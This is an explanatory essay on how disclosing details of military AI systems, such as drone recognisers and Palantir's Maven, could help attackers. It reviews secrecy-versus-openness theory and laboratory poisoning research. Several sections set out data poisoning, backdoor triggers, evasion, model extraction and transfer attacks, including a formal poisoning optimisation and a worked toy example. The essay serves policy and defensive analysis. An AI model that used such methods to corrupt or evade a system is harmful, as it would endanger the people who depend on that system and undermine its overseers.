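# The security risks of disclosing how military AI systems work

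## What can be disclosed about a military AI system, and what an attacker could do with it

Armed forces use machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) to find vehicles in drone video, sort intelligence and suggest targets. Legislators, courts, allied governments and the public ask how this software works and how often it makes mistakes. The answers can range from confirming that a system exists to providing a copy of it, and an enemy can read whatever the public can. The security risk of disclosure is the help it gives an enemy beyond what the enemy could have found out or guessed anyway.

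In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Marijan (2025) writes that too much openness about how systems function can be dangerous because it "might reveal pathways for malicious actors to poison data" or interfere with operations. The claim is plausible, but she gives it one sentence, with no example, experiment or citation, and spends most of the paper arguing for more transparency. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, makes nearly the opposite claim, that an adversary has a harder time manipulating a model that must explain what it is doing. It is just as brief and also offers no evidence. Both claims could be true, since Marijan has outsiders in mind and the Lincoln Laboratory group is mostly thinking of a system's own users. Either claim is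 easier to test for a specific system, a specific piece of information and a specific attack.

### Two kinds of system

The simpler kind is a recogniser aboard a drone. A camera feeds pictures to a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and the network returns a label (tank, lorry, bus) and usually a confidence score. Training sets the weights. Gadepally and colleagues point out that the military may have to run such models on small, low-power computers without the cloud, because communications in the field are poor or insecure. In that case the drone carries the weights, and an enemy who recovers it after a crash may get a copy of a model that no government chose to disclose.

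A decision-support system is software that processes data and recommends assessments, targets or actions to a human commander. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), it combines object detection from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply data, so a recogniser's output can be one of many inputs. The Marine Corps describes the system as government-owned and contractor-operated. The contract ceiling is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

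Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The article also reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. This consolidation presumably makes corrupting Maven more useful to an enemy than it used to be.

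*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of how such a system is used in a strike. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from civilians who have noticed unusual movement. It returns a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. Then new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby, and gets one with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate. A human still authorises the strike, but by then the software has shaped the choice. Because anybody can post on social media, an enemy could feed the system false information without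 breaking into it.

### Who learns what

Marijan distinguishes between internal and external transparency, which diplomats tend to call by one name. Internal transparency means that the armed force's own operators, commanders, testers and auditors can see how a system works. External transparency means giving information to outsiders, including legislators, allies, rival states, researchers and the public. Governments find internal transparency much easier to promise, and the US-led Political Declaration on military AI of 2023 calls for this kind.

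Information disclosed internally can get out more easily than the word "internal" suggests. When more than 100,000 people have accounts and a contractor runs the platform, the internal audience is already large, though most of those people will never see the design documents.

External transparency also comes in very different amounts. One can arrange them as a ladder, from the least technical detail to the most.

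| What outsiders learn | For instance | What it could offer an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | An army confirms that it uses software to recommend targets | A reason to look for weaknesses, and little else |
| Purpose and rules of use | Which decisions it supports; who must approve a strike | Behaviour to exploit, such as places that the rules put off limits |
| Test results | Accuracy by terrain, weather and type of object | The conditions in which the system does badly |
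| Data sources | The sensors, archives and public feeds behind it | Places to plant false examples or false inputs |
| Architecture and defences | The type of network; the filters against manipulated inputs | A better imitation to practise on, and a way around the filters |
| Model weights | The trained model itself | Unlimited private rehearsal on an exact copy |

The last column is inferred from how the attacks work, and only experiments can show how useful each item would be to an attacker. More detailed disclosures are not always more dangerous. A table of test failures might help an enemy commander more than the name of the network would.

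Many of the disclosures diplomats have proposed are low on this ladder. Marijan recounts a 2015 suggestion by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that states exchange their standards and procedures for deploying autonomous weapons, and say how much human control each system has. She also cites nuclear powers that have disclosed how many delivery systems and roughly how many warheads they hold, numbers that don't reveal the weapons' designs. States already worry about how much detail to share about testing, and she does not expect third-party evaluation in the near term. Her own warning is about disclosing how systems *function*, so it applies mainly to the upper rungs, where few governments propose to go.

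Many details of a military AI system can become public, as they have with Maven. The press has reported its existence, purpose, maker, cost, number of users and broad categories of data, quoting officials on several of these. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that Maven reportedly includes Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. If so, an adversary could buy access to a model similar to that component and experiment on it, although the military configuration may behave differently.

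### Where attacks strike in a system's life

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a widely used classification of attacks on machine learning. Its last finished edition, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A draft successor, Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses the same dimensions and is open for comment until December 18, 2026. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions by itself.

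Building a recogniser starts with collecting and labelling pictures. At this stage an attacker can poison the data by inserting or altering some of the examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The crudest attacks degrade the model's performance overall. More careful ones change its answer on a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the deployed model's inputs. To plant and use a backdoor in a military recogniser, the attacker would have to get doctored pictures containing the trigger pattern into the training data and later put the same pattern on real vehicles.

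Poisoning a model's training data is demanding, but an enemy has an advantage because the training pictures often show its own equipment. An army that knows a rival is photographing its vehicles can partly control what the rival's model learns from. NIST describes a similar attack, "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker controls the examples but someone else labels them.

During training, a supplier or an intruder can tamper with the model's weights or the code that produces them. That code often includes open-source libraries, and many developers start from a model that someone else trained. Disclosing the list of suppliers is what helps an attacker do this.

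A defender might detect poisoning during testing. NIST says that poisoning that degrades a model across the board usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Backdoors are harder to detect because the model performs normally until the trigger appears. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that starts to target allied forces, and note that researchers have seen the failure modes on their list in experiments with frontier models. Test reports can also be useful to an attacker because they show the limits of what a system can do. As an example of such a limit, Marijan describes a reconnaissance system that works well in Ukraine and is then sent to a desert. She also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who says that adversaries have every incentive to push a conflict toward situations for which the AI has no training. A published test report could help them identify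 those situations.

Once the system is in the field, an attacker can change its inputs without touching the model. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input so that the model gives a wrong output. NIST's physical examples include black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed glasses frames that fooled face recognition. Sensor deception is broader and older. A decoy or spoofed signal presents something false that might also fool a human analyst, while jamming overwhelms a sensor or radio link with noise. Knowing which sensors the system carries helps an attacker use these methods, but the details of the neural network may hardly matter.

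Deployment also allows model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's behaviour or parameters from its outputs. To do this, the attacker must be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs. Any customer of a commercial web service can do both, but an enemy observing a drone sees only some of the results, such as whether it turned toward a decoy, and an attacker can't query Maven without an account.

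Updating a model gives the enemy another chance to influence its training data. If engineers retrain a recogniser on footage from operations, the enemy supplies part of that data simply by being filmed. NIST describes a civilian parallel in industrial plants, where attack detectors are often retrained on recent readings to keep up with slow changes in the equipment. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor so that the detector later ignores a real attack. Updating also helps the defender, because it makes the enemy's knowledge of the old version less useful. How much less depends on how well an attack on one model works on another.

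### How much the attacker has to know

That last point turns out to matter a great deal, and a little mathematics shows why. Write *x* for a picture, *f* for the recogniser and *t* for the wrong label that the attacker wants. One early formulation of evasion looks for the smallest change *δ* that produces the wrong label:

minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

Here ‖*δ*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, so when it is small, the altered picture looks almost the same as the original. The hard part is knowing which pixels to change, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel affects the output, and follow it step by step.

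NIST defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. It calls these very strong assumptions and says researchers study such attacks mainly to test systems against the worst possible adversary.

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to query it. Without access to the gradient, the attacker uses the model's answers to estimate it or to trace the boundary between one label and another. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to send to a web service, but against a drone, each one could require driving a painted lorry under an enemy aircraft and observing the response, which would be impractical to repeat a thousand times.

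A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target model's internals. The attacker builds or borrows a surrogate model, develops a white-box attack against it, and tries the result on the real target. Some versions query the target to train the surrogate, while others don't. The method can succeed because different models trained for the same task often learn similar boundaries between labels. NIST cites research that attributes success to the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Attackers can also use a surrogate to prepare poisoned data.

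Much of the argument about secrecy depends on transfer, which is how well attacks developed on an attacker's own surrogate model work against the real system. If attacks transfer well, hiding the weights gives little protection and publishing them adds little risk. If they transfer badly, secrecy gives much more protection, and each disclosure that lets the enemy build a closer surrogate matters more. Cryptographers prefer not to rely on such secrecy and follow Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Real partial disclosures mostly produce what NIST calls gray-box attackers, who might know the architecture but not the weights, or have data resembling the training set. Results for attackers with full or minimal knowledge do not settle how dangerous gray-box attackers are.

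Real attackers do not always use gradients. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. These techniques require no inside knowledge of the detector. However, an army with a laboratory and a strong motive might use more advanced methods than fraudsters do.

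There was little direct military evidence when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up SABER, a programme to attack American battlefield AI and find its weaknesses. DARPA wrote that researchers had usually tested poisoning, evasion and model stealing under far cleaner conditions than a battlefield offers, and that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in a DARPA news item that no well-developed capability existed to assess fielded systems for such vulnerabilities. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA's guide for prospective bidders, says the attacking team must deal with several sensors at once, on a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (laser ranging) and a drone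 with colour and thermal cameras. The team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so that DARPA can measure how much each level of access helps an attacker.

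## What theory says about hiding or publishing a design

The debate over whether to hide a military system's design began long before neural networks. The oldest argument comes from cryptography, and lawyers and political scientists have since added others. These arguments all depend on assumptions about what an attacker can learn and how fast a defender can respond, and some of those assumptions don't fit a trained model.

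### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, on how armies should encrypt their messages. One of his six requirements was that a system "must not require secrecy", so that it would cause no trouble if an enemy stole it (translation from Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*). Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used."

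Both men made an exception for the key, the short secret that sets up a cipher for a particular user or day. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and an enemy who knows how the cipher works still doesn't know which key is in use. If the enemy captures a cipher machine with its key, the army can issue new keys and keep using the same machines.

Neither Kerckhoffs nor Shannon said that an army should publish its designs. An engineer can assume that the enemy will learn everything, build accordingly, and still keep the plans secret. Hall and colleagues favor openness, but they call the idea that hiding a system protects it "in a technical sense *correct*", because attackers first have to work out what they are attacking. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which is known as security by obscurity. It gives the owner a false sense of safety, and it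 tends to make systems worse over the years because fewer people look for mistakes.

That second objection is the main argument for publishing. When NIST chooses a new cryptographic standard, it requires candidates to be fully described in public and invites anyone to attack them. Companies then use the winning algorithms in products whose overall design they keep secret, so even in cryptography, often only one component is public.

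Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws they report. A published drone recogniser might do badly on both counts. Few outsiders have the thermal footage or the hardware to examine it properly, and the enemy would be among those with the strongest motive to try. An army can also get some of the same scrutiny from outside testing programmes without publishing the design.

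### How a trained model differs from a cipher

Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to a recogniser requires deciding which part is the key. The obvious candidate is the weights, the numbers that training produces. The designer would then keep the weights secret and publish the architecture and training method.

Publishing an AI system's design and keeping its weights secret gives less protection than publishing a cipher and keeping its key secret. A cipher's key is random, so the design contains no information about it. Weights come from applying a training procedure to data, so an attacker with a similar procedure and data can produce a model that behaves much like the original. The attacker can practise on this surrogate even if it is inexact, whereas an almost correct key is useless against a good cipher. Hall and colleagues also argue that ordinary computer security usually has a clear line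 between a system's design and the private information inside it, but that AI blurs this line because the training data largely determines how the system behaves.

A weakness in a recogniser is also harder to fix than a compromised key, which can take minutes to change. Engineers may need to collect new pictures, retrain the model, test it again and install it on every drone, and they can't be sure that they have removed the weakness or that they haven't introduced another. Hall and colleagues mention that the AI researcher Sam Marks has suggested that, for this reason, AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security. Publishing a flaw in a web browser usually leads to a patch, but publishing a way to make a virus more dangerous doesn't make people less vulnerable to it.

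A weakness found in one model may also persist in its successors. Engineers often train the next version on much of the same data or start from the old weights. Since attacks can transfer even between separately trained models, a model and its direct successor probably share some weaknesses. Publishing a retired recogniser could therefore help an enemy attack the current one, though it would take experiments to show how much.

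Another difference is that disclosure can make a system less useful even if it has no flaws. Suppose targeting software ranks buildings partly by how much radio traffic comes from them. An enemy who learns this can mislead the software by putting its radios in an empty building, even though the software works exactly as its designers intended. Hall and colleagues discuss this under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they know of no good analogue in security research.

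The usual argument against secrecy is that hiding a system doesn't remove its flaws. Hall and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack that somebody found, so an enemy can still discover it independently. They give the example of anonymised data. Companies and public bodies released supposedly anonymous records, and became more careful only after researchers showed that they could identify the people in them. Experts had voiced doubts earlier, to little effect. But the example also gives a reason for caution about publishing, because nobody could take back the data that was already public.

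Some invented numbers show how slow repair affects this argument. Suppose that if an army publishes its design, both sides learn of a flaw at once, and the army is exposed for as long as the repair takes, *r* months. If it keeps the design secret, there is a probability *p* that the enemy finds the flaw first, and in that case the army notices *g* months later and only then starts on the repair. Otherwise the army finds and fixes the flaw in time. Publishing then gives the shorter expected exposure when

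*r* < *p*(*g* + *r*)

Let *p* be one half and *g* six months. For ordinary software that takes a month to patch, publishing means one month of exposure and secrecy means three and a half on average, so publishing is better. For a model that takes a year to repair, publishing means twelve months of exposure and secrecy means nine on average, so secrecy is better. If the enemy is certain to find the flaw first (*p* = 1), publishing is better however long the repair takes. The reply is therefore strongest when the enemy would find the flaw anyway, and weakest when the flaw is hard to find and hard to fix. This calculation is simplified, since an army that knows about a flaw can restrict how it uses the system while it waits for a repair.

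Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) cover the same disagreement more briefly in *Implementing Responsible AI*. They accept that revealing a network's architecture and training procedure can help someone attack it, but note that the argument for secrecy resembles the discredited argument for closed software. They suggest partial transparency to trusted parties, with more detail for those who are trusted more. This compromise is sensible, but they base it on a survey of other people's arguments and don't measure how much any particular detail helps an attacker.

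### When disclosure helps the defender

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compared two opposite slogans among security experts. Computer scientists said that there is no security through obscurity, and military people said that loose lips sink ships. Swire tried to work out when each is right by separating two effects of disclosure. Disclosure can help attackers by telling them about a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It can also help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness, or by alerting more of them to it. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four cases.

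| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Public domain covers information anyone can already find, such as the existence of Maven. Information sharing is the awkward case because a warning about a flaw in widely used software, for example, reaches both the people who must fix it and the people who want to exploit it.

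The model helps sort cases but doesn't calculate an answer. *Swire on Disclosure*, a 2004 post on Shostack + Friends Blog, called it "semi-mathematical" because it uses rankings of high and low instead of numbers. Some evidence supports the first effect. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of software flaws, found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets than limited disclosure did, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. But those disclosures were about specific flaws, and a general description of how a system works would presumably help attackers less.

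Swire classes military secrets as a case where disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little, because an army knows who its defenders are and can order them to install a fix without announcing it publicly. Open source software, by contrast, has many users whom no one can contact privately or order to install a fix.

This assumption fits some parts of a military AI system better than others. The Pentagon can presumably order an update to Maven, but it can't order every hospital, bank and foreign government to update an open-source library they share with Maven, so a flaw in that library belongs under information sharing. The same is true of a flaw in a commercial language model used in a decision-support system. Keeping such a flaw secret protects the army's copy for a while but leaves everyone else's exposed.

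Swire's other main idea is that hiding a defence helps less after the first attack. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. The first trespasser may well fall in. If he survives, or if his friends hear the crash, the next trespasser walks around it. Hiding the pit is therefore less useful when attacks are repeated, when attackers can learn from each attempt, and when they tell each other what they learned. Swire treats these as one question, how close each attack is to being a first attack.

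Hiding a design usually does little to protect computer systems, because attackers can keep trying. They can probe a firewall thousands of times from a safe distance. Someone trying to break a popular program can buy many copies, so if eleven of twelve possible routes lead to a trap that freezes the program, he loses eleven copies and gets in on the twelfth. An army attacking a walled city, by contrast, loses soldiers and may get only one try.

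A recogniser on a drone looks more like the city, because an enemy can't easily test it repeatedly. Swire also contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can record many intruders without any of them learning where it is. By that reasoning, the workings of a recogniser that only collects intelligence should stay secret longer than those of one that steers weapons, since the enemy learns that a decoy worked when a weapon strikes it. A long war weakens both arguments for secrecy, because an army can make many attempts over several years and pass on the results quickly.

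Swire distinguishes between first and repeated attacks, but a surrogate model lets an attacker do much of the repeating in private, where mistakes have no consequences. If the attacks he develops also work well on the real system, his first real attempt is in effect a repeated one. The distinction then depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the real system, and Fenaux and colleagues have devised a formal game to study this problem.

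Swire suggests moving the hidden pits if attackers can learn where they are. If the defender fills in some and digs others at unpredictable times, even a map that was perfect last week becomes unreliable. Retraining a model is the nearest equivalent, but much of what an attacker learned about the old model may still be true of the new one. Switching between models trained on different data might work better, though an army would have to build, test and maintain all of them.

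Swire also expects defenders to learn from attacks and improve the system by repairing its weak spots. Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity objected to comparing physical and digital security in this way. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Aitel (2004) asked, and then asked whether Swire would know if someone had stolen his chair. The objection seems even stronger for machine learning. A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and a recogniser that misses a camouflaged tank gives no sign that it missed one. An army may therefore get much less of the learning that is supposed to compensate for openness, unless it deliberately attacks its own systems.

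Swire also argues that government agencies face no market test and so have strong incentives to hide more than is good for society, which is a reason to distrust officials who say a secret is necessary. His follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates security motives for secrecy from commercial ones. A contractor that refuses to describe its model may be protecting soldiers or its lead over a rival bidder, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone.

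### What an inspection gives away

Swire's attackers are mostly hackers and armies. But a state may also disclose information to a rival government because it wants the rival to learn something, for instance that the state is keeping to an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that this is so difficult because an inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or to build up its own forces.

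Their model has two states. One can arm in secret, and the other watches. In each period, arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. The watching state detects an attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher if the first state opens itself to inspection. Let *G* be what the first state would gain by becoming newly armed, compared with being caught and punished, and let *S* be the surplus that both sides share if they avoid an arms race or war. *δ*, a number just under 1, measures how much they care about the future. Without inspections, an agreement can hold only if

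*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward a cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. A cheater can lose it either because the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious or because the other side detects the attempt first.

Suppose the disputed issues are worth 1 per period, with *δ* = 0.95, *k* = 0.2, *G* = 10 and *S* = 3. If arming has a 10% chance of success per period, the watching state needs to detect about 18% of attempts. If the chance doubles to 20%, it needs to detect about half. These numbers are made up, but they show why weapons that a state can develop quickly need much closer monitoring.

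With inspections, *τ* has a minimum, set by a similar condition, and now also a maximum. As *τ* rises, the inspectors see more of the other state's bases, forces and weaknesses, and at some point their government would rather use this knowledge than keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection can sustain an agreement. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always find an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. An online appendix by Coe and Vaynman shows that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

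Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. Coe and Vaynman note that these arms races account for almost 40% of all the world's arming in the past two centuries, though that figure includes all the arming in those races, not just the part caused by the problem the theory describes.

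They expect the problem to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to deploy and similar to civilian products, and for those that sit close to other secrets. They therefore expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. Military AI seems to resemble cyber weapons on each of these points. If an agreement required a human to approve every strike, inspectors would want to see the software that connects the recogniser to the weapon, but that software might also show them how to confuse the recogniser. The inspected state could also install a different version the day after they left. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states don't want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology, which is a particular difficulty with AI.

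Two assumptions of the model look doubtful for AI, and both make it too optimistic. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. An inspector testing a neural network could easily mistake an error for a violation, and a state that expects punishment for honest errors has less reason to sign. They also assume that a state can shut inspectors out and return to the position it would have been in had it never admitted them. This is reasonable when the concern is spies at a base or current information about troops, but an inspector who has copied a network's weights still has them after leaving, and they stay useful at least until the state retrains the network.

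Still, the argument is about agreements that need proof. Confidence-building measures, such as publishing the rules for approving strikes or telling a rival how drones are tested, may have some value even if nobody can check everything disclosed. Factors other than the technical trade-off also affect whether rivals agree. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

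### When a state gains by revealing a capability

States also disclose things to frighten others. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks. The machine works, but it deters nobody because the Soviet Union hasn't told anyone about it.

Green and Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the enemy understands them. A new tank, by contrast, is still useful after the enemy has read about it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret because it feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. Spies eventually gave the secret away, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the lost ability.

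Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, propose two tests for whether a state should reveal a secret military capability during a long peacetime rivalry. The tests are whether the state has a substitute if the enemy counters the capability, and how easily the enemy could counter it. They think states in such rivalries have more reason to reveal than most scholars had supposed. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command. It was unusual and probably easy to counter, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted conversations of Soviet air defence crews to show that Moscow was lying. The intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and the Soviets would have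 needed a lot of time and money to change their communications system.

A state can sometimes get the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by showing what a weapon does and hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical details. Holmes (2020), reviewing the 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a navy that reveals the range at which it can hit a ship but keeps the missile's technical data secret.

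The Pentagon has done something like this with Maven by announcing how many targets it helped to strike. But it may be harder to prove what a recogniser can do without exposing its weaknesses. A navy can demonstrate a missile by firing it at a target ship while foreign observers watch. A claim that software finds 95% of tanks is hard to believe without the test data, and more convincing data is also more likely to help an attacker because it may show which tanks the software misses.

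Green and Long's two tests also give mixed results for AI. An army with radar, satellites and human scouts can reveal more about one recogniser, because it has substitutes if the enemy learns to fool it. How fast the enemy can respond depends on what it has learned. It would need years to replace a fleet of vehicles, but its soldiers can put up nets or inflatable decoys in an afternoon. Others may also copy what they see. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discussed the risks of technological diffusion in reply to the 2020 article.

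For Green and Long, the benefits of disclosure are deterring enemies, reassuring allies and shaping a long rivalry. They assign no value to informing a legislator who wants to know how often a targeting system mistakes a bus for a lorry. Swire does include an "accountability effect" in his 2001 draft, by which openness makes a system's owner answerable for things such as obeying the law, but he doesn't say how to weigh it against a military loss.

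Secrecy also has military drawbacks. Green and Long report that many participants in classified war games aren't cleared to know how the most secret programmes work, and have to take their effects on trust. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that troops who can't practise with a weapon in realistic conditions will probably use it badly. This matters for AI because an operator who has never seen a recogniser fail won't know when to doubt it. These are arguments for transparency within the military, which doesn't require telling outsiders anything.

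The theory may fit the attacker even better than the defender. A method of fooling an enemy's recogniser is a clandestine capability in Green and Long's sense, because the enemy can retrain the model or change its tactics once it finds out. Under their first test, a state with only one such method, and no substitute for it, should keep it secret and save it for a war. A lack of reported peacetime attacks on military AI systems would therefore be only weak evidence that no rival has one ready.

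## Experiments on poisoning training data, and what the attacker had to know

Since states have reason to keep their methods of attack secret, most public knowledge of data poisoning comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers can vary how much the attacker knows and measure how much each extra piece of information helps. Many instead assume the attacker knows everything and report only that the attack works.

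### How poisoned examples change a model

During training, software shows the model examples in batches, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The final weights balance the errors across all the examples, so poisoned examples shift them.

Suppose a crude recogniser scores each vehicle for how much it looks like a tank, and classifies it as a tank if the score is closer to the average tank in the training data than to the average lorry. The training data contains ten lorries that average 2 and ten tanks that average 8, so the boundary is at 5. The enemy has a tank that scores 5.5 and wants it to pass as a lorry. The enemy gets six more lorries into the training data, each scoring 5. They are real lorries with correct labels, but they raise the lorry average to about 3.1 and the boundary to about 5.56, so the recogniser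 classifies the tank as a lorry.

The enemy could work out that six lorries would be enough only if it knew how the software calculates the score, where it draws the boundary and what else is in the training data. If the data had contained 100 clean lorries instead of ten, the enemy would have needed 51.

Researchers write the general problem as two optimisations, one inside the other. Let *D* be the clean training data, *P* the poisoned examples, *θ* the model's weights, and *ℓ* the loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the model is about an example. The attacker may add at most *n* examples:

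choose *P* to minimise *G*(*θ*\*), where *θ*\* is the *θ* that minimises the sum of *ℓ*(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*) over all examples (*x*, *y*) in *D* and *P*

In the first half, the attacker chooses examples in advance that will lead the defender's training to weights the attacker wants. The second half is the defender's ordinary training, which finds the weights that best fit the data, including the poison. *G* measures how far the result is from what the attacker wants. Solving the problem exactly requires the defender's data, model and training procedure. An attacker who lacks them can solve it for a surrogate model and hope the poison also works on the real one.

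*G* depends on the attacker's aim. For general degradation, *G* is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the attacker wants as low as possible. For a targeted error, the attacker picks one input *t* and a wrong label *y*′, and *G* is the loss *ℓ*(*f*_θ(*t*), *y*′), which is small when the model gives *t* that label. For a backdoor, *G* is the average of the same loss over many inputs that contain the trigger. Attackers who want a targeted error or a backdoor usually also need the model to do well on everything else, or the defender will notice in testing.

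A backdoor attacker can often skip the calculation. If enough training examples pair the trigger with the chosen behaviour, the model will probably learn the connection through ordinary training, as it would any other regularity in the data.

### Hiding the features, the algorithm or the data

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, complained that researchers used the same words for very different attackers. A "black-box" attacker in one paper knew every input feature the model used, while in another the attacker had only the raw data. The University of Maryland group proposed describing attackers on four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. Features are the properties of an example that the model looks at, such as the permissions a phone app asks for. The algorithm is the learning method, and instances are the training examples the attacker has.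 Leverage is the set of features the attacker can change, so it concerns power more than knowledge.

They then built a targeted attack called StingRay. It starts with examples that already have the label the attacker wants, gives them a few of the target's features, and discards any that would noticeably damage the model. This is clean-label poisoning, so the altered examples have to look right to whoever labels them. To check whether this was realistic, they altered Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. Of 11,847 altered apps whose originals VirusTotal had rated harmless, 89% were still rated harmless.

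Of the two most informative tests, one targeted a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and the other targeted a simpler classifier that detects malicious Android apps from 545,333 possible features. In each test, the attacker prepared the poisoned training data using a surrogate model and then used it against the real one. The table shows how often the real model made the error the attacker intended.

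| What the attacker lacked | Photographs | Malicious apps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Part of the training data | 68% (knew 70% of it) | 27% (knew 10% of it) |
| Some or all of the real training data, but had similar data | 62–69% | 21–29% |

With StingRay, an attacker who had full knowledge needed an average of 16 poisoned photographs in a training set of about 50,000, and 77 poisoned apps in a training set of about 85,000. The poisoned photograph models kept about 97% of their normal performance and the app models about 99%, so a general accuracy test would hardly have raised suspicion.

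For photographs, secrecy made little difference. Suciu and colleagues conclude that hiding the architecture adds little protection, partly because good open-source architectures are easy to find. For malicious apps, hiding the features helped far more than hiding anything else. Judging by its surrogate model, an attacker who knew 20% of the features would have expected to succeed 79% of the time, but actually succeeded 3% of the time. A state in that position might go to war relying on an attack that doesn't work.

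A drone's recogniser is more like the photograph classifier, because it works out its own features from the pixels, so there is no list of features to hide. The nearest equivalent to such a list may be the choice of sensors. An enemy who doesn't know that a recogniser also uses thermal images might prepare examples that look right only in colour images. If so, the list of sensors is a more valuable secret than the type of network. But this is a guess, since the photograph experiment hid only the edges of the pictures, not a whole sensor.

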